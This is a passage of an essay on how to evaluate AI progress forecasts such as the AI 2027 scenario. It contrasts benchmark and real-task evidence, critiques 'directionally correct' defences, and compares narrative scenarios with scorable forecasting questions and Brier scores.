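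In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses different data and reaches nearly the opposite verdict to the AI Futures Project. He finds that on real tasks inside AI companies, AI systems succeed 80% of the time when the task would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI. According to the AI 2027 chart, they should by now be handling tasks that take months. He calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real-world tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that its writers were forecasting METR's benchmark and knew that real work might be much harder.

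AI 2027 is five months too slow by one measure and a hundredfold too optimistic by another. Both could be correct, since AI might speed up a company's research a great deal while failing at most long tasks. The scenario's detail made the comparison possible but didn't determine which measure to use. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

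### Direction and speed

Defenders of a scenario that gets its dates wrong can say that it was still "directionally correct". In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. He doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. But he thinks the best arguments for scepticism show at most that change will be slower and smaller, and that the direction alone is hugely important.

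He is right that direction matters. A government that expects AI to automate most research by 2045 has good reason to start preparing, even if it is sure AI 2027 is wrong. But claims about direction have much less content in Popper's sense. "AI will take over more and more of AI research" would fit full automation in 2027, 2040 or 2080, and no missed date could refute it. A writer who persuades readers with exact dates and then defends only the direction has given up the testability that was supposed to justify the detail.

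AI 2027's warning also depends on speed. If the same improvements took twenty years, the leaders in the scenario wouldn't have to choose in a hurry, and the reasons for expecting a catastrophe would be much weaker.

Williams's own evidence suggests that some critics were wrong about speed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters probably expected AI to get better at mathematics, but thought it would take longer. This counts in favour of people who expected fast progress, and calling them "directionally correct" would give them too little credit.

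Calling a prediction "directionally correct" can also make a failure look better than it was. Collier told Kokotajlo that he had been directionally correct about chip factories, since companies were planning many new ones, though nearly all were late. But Kokotajlo had predicted that the chip shortage would ease, and it got worse. Whether he had the direction right depends on whether he is judged on the factories or the shortage.

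Grading by pace carries a similar risk, because any delay can be expressed as a percentage. If the next grading put progress at 30% of the predicted pace, the writers could push back the remaining events and keep the scenario. Their method includes checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they give no threshold for this. They could fix this by announcing a result that would make them give up their view that progress will be fast, such as AI speeding up research by less than a factor of 1.5 at the end of 2028.

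### Stories and lists of questions

The usual alternative to a scenario is a list of forecasting questions, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project helped write, analyses a survey of this kind. Respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. AI 2027 also predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified but was much closer on revenue, though it predicted only one company's revenue. Two measures are too few to show which method works better.

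A list is much easier to score, because each answer can be a probability. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence, but scores on a hundred questions make clear whose probabilities were better.

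Nobody can score a story like this, because it doesn't give a probability for each event. The predictions in a story also tend to be wrong together. If AI progresses a quarter more slowly than the writers assumed, that one error will make most of their dates wrong, so a reader shouldn't count each missed date as a separate error.

A story does show how events affect one another, which most lists leave out. A list might include the questions of whether China will concentrate its AI chips and whether a leading American company will slow down for safety. In AI 2027, the first makes the second less likely. Forecasters can express this with conditional questions, such as how likely the company is to slow down if its closest rival is two months behind, but someone has to think of those questions, and writing a story can help. Kokotajlo told Collier that he considers stories a complement to ordinary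 forecasting, which he encourages everyone to do as well.

For each important step in a scenario, writers could add a question with a deadline, a probability given the earlier steps, and a source that will settle it. Most of the questions should be about the middle of the story, where the fast and gradual views disagree and people still have time to act on the answers. In April 2025, AI 2027 could have given a probability that AI would be speeding up a leading company's research by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and named who would have to confirm it. Readers would then have known in advance how much METR's report should change their minds.
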